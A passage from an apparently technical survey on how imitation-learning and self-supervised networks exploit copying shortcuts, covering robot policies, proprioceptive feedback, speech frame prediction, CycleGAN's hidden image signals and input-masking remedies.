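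*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of auxiliary outputs depends on the task. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers added an auxiliary output for this count. Predictions of the count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had probably found a cue that works only in expert recordings, such as elapsed time, which would track the count if experts press buttons at a steady pace.

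Policies trained to predict 50 future actions relied less on such cues than policies trained to predict 10, even when the robot carried out only 10 of the 50 before predicting again.

Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the training data, which can cover only a tiny share of all possible histories. Their method, BPP, has a vision-language model pick out a few important frames, such as those where the robot presses a button, and gives the policy only these and the current observation. On real robots, its success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's. Keeping only a few separate moments also removes most pairs of successive frames, which should make the last action harder to recover.

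More data would not always help, however. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which copying the input is the exact solution of the imitation problem, no matter how much data there is. It also notes that, apart from asking the expert for new answers during training, which is expensive, each known form of the problem has needed its own remedy, and that nobody has shown any of these remedies to work on another form.

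### Joint positions and feedback

A network can also predict the next action from a robot's measurements of its own joints, because the arm follows similar trajectories in every demonstration. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removes these measurements and uses only camera images. Without the measurements, the average success rate rose from 0% to 85% when the researchers changed the height of the scene, and from 6% to 64% when they changed it horizontally. The method requires wide-angle cameras on the wrists and actions defined relative to the hand. This setup probably makes removing the measurements more effective, because a camera that moves with the hand shows where an object is relative to the hand but gives little information about the hand's absolute position.

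A milder option is to add noise. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements. During training, it multiplies measurements of the body's own state by random factors to reduce overfitting to them.

But the effect of noise in training may not last once the robot acts on its own. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied policies that receive a noisy reading of an object's position. Demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's own position is a second source of information about where it is. The policies gave the reading a weight of

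α = V/(V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the error variance of the estimate from the arm's position. This is the two-weight formula in another notation, and it predicted the policies' sensitivity to the reading with an average error of 0.025.

In use, the policy moves the arm, so the arm's position is no longer independent evidence. Suppose α is 0.2 and the reading is always 10 cm too far to the left. The policy first aims 2 cm too far left. If the arm moves there and the position estimate shifts with it, the policy next aims 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 cm too far left, and the aiming error keeps growing towards 10 cm. In Malili's tests, sensitivity to a constant error exceeded α in all 15 policies that qualified for the comparison, and 8 of them followed the error completely. Because this feedback passes through the robot's surroundings, a mask can block it only by hiding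 the arm's position altogether.

### Speech frames that resemble their neighbours

Speech models that predict later frames of a recording face a similar problem, even without feedback. Each frame describes a short slice of sound, and neighbouring frames are so alike that repeating the latest one may predict the next one well. In *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) therefore trained networks to predict a frame several steps ahead.

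The further ahead the target frame is, the more a network gains by learning something other than copying. If frames n steps apart have a correlation of 0.95ⁿ, repeating the latest frame to predict n steps ahead gives an average squared error of 2(1 − 0.95ⁿ) times the variance. That is 0.10 times the variance for one step, 0.29 for three and 0.80 for ten.

To test the features, Chung and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech. The error rates were:

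| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one layer | 39.4% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| Network with three layers | 37.2% | 36.7% | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 38.8% |

The unprocessed frames gave an error rate of 50.0%, so the network learned more from predicting even one step ahead than it would have from copying. The best distance also depends on the task, and predicting only one step ahead gave the lowest error for telling speakers apart.

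### Hidden signals in translated images

A network can even create its own copy of the input. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without training on matched pairs. One network turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training requires the maps to look real and the final photograph to match the original. The designers hoped the visible content of the map would carry the information needed to rebuild the photograph.

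Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that when one network turned aerial photographs into maps and a second turned the maps back into photographs, the reconstructions contained details not visible in the maps. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed only plain grey there. The first network had encoded the details in a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the second had learned to decode it. A map does not normally record the colour of every roof, so the networks could reconstruct the photograph accurately only by hiding information in the map.

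Removing direct connections between the original photograph and the second network would not help, because the photograph already reaches that network only through the map. Noise in the map with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels, out of 256, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed it. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a hidden signal with a standard deviation of one level can carry at most 0.08 bits per brightness value through such noise. Adding the noise during training should therefore limit how much can be hidden in the map, though Chu and colleagues did not test this. They suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, which would remove the need to hide them.

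### Choosing what to mask

A mask should cover every input that carries the information to be blocked, but the designer cannot identify these inputs from correlations alone. In the thermometer example, a very accurate second thermometer might predict the first as well as the data logger does. Only the logger would repeat a fault in the first thermometer, so the designer should mask the logger and keep the second thermometer. To tell them apart, the designer has to know where each value comes from, or alter the first thermometer's reading and see which of the other two values changes.

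De Haan and colleagues automated the second approach. They trained one policy with randomly chosen masks and gave it the current mask as an extra input, so that a single network learned a policy for every mask. They then ran it with different masks and estimated how each input affected the total reward. On two control tasks, this found the right mask within tens of runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state, and needs neither rewards nor further answers from the expert. The method provably does not mask inputs that influence the expert. It may leave some harmful inputs unmasked, but varying the starting state reduces this problem.

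Both methods work best when each input carries either useful or harmful information, not both. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of one control task, the reward fell from −137 to −145. For the video games, they first had to train another network to split each image into separate variables.

If the useful and harmful information cannot be separated in this way, a penalty on the hidden representation can still remove the harmful information and keep most of the useful information. The designer must either specify what to remove, such as the previous action, or limit the total amount of information with a bottleneck. The penalty also depends on a good measure of how much harmful information remains. If an adversary cannot recover the previous action, the information may be gone, or the adversary may be too weak to find it. When Seo and colleagues tested Wen and colleagues' method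 on Hopper with their own measure, the policy's dependence on the previous action had not fallen throughout training.
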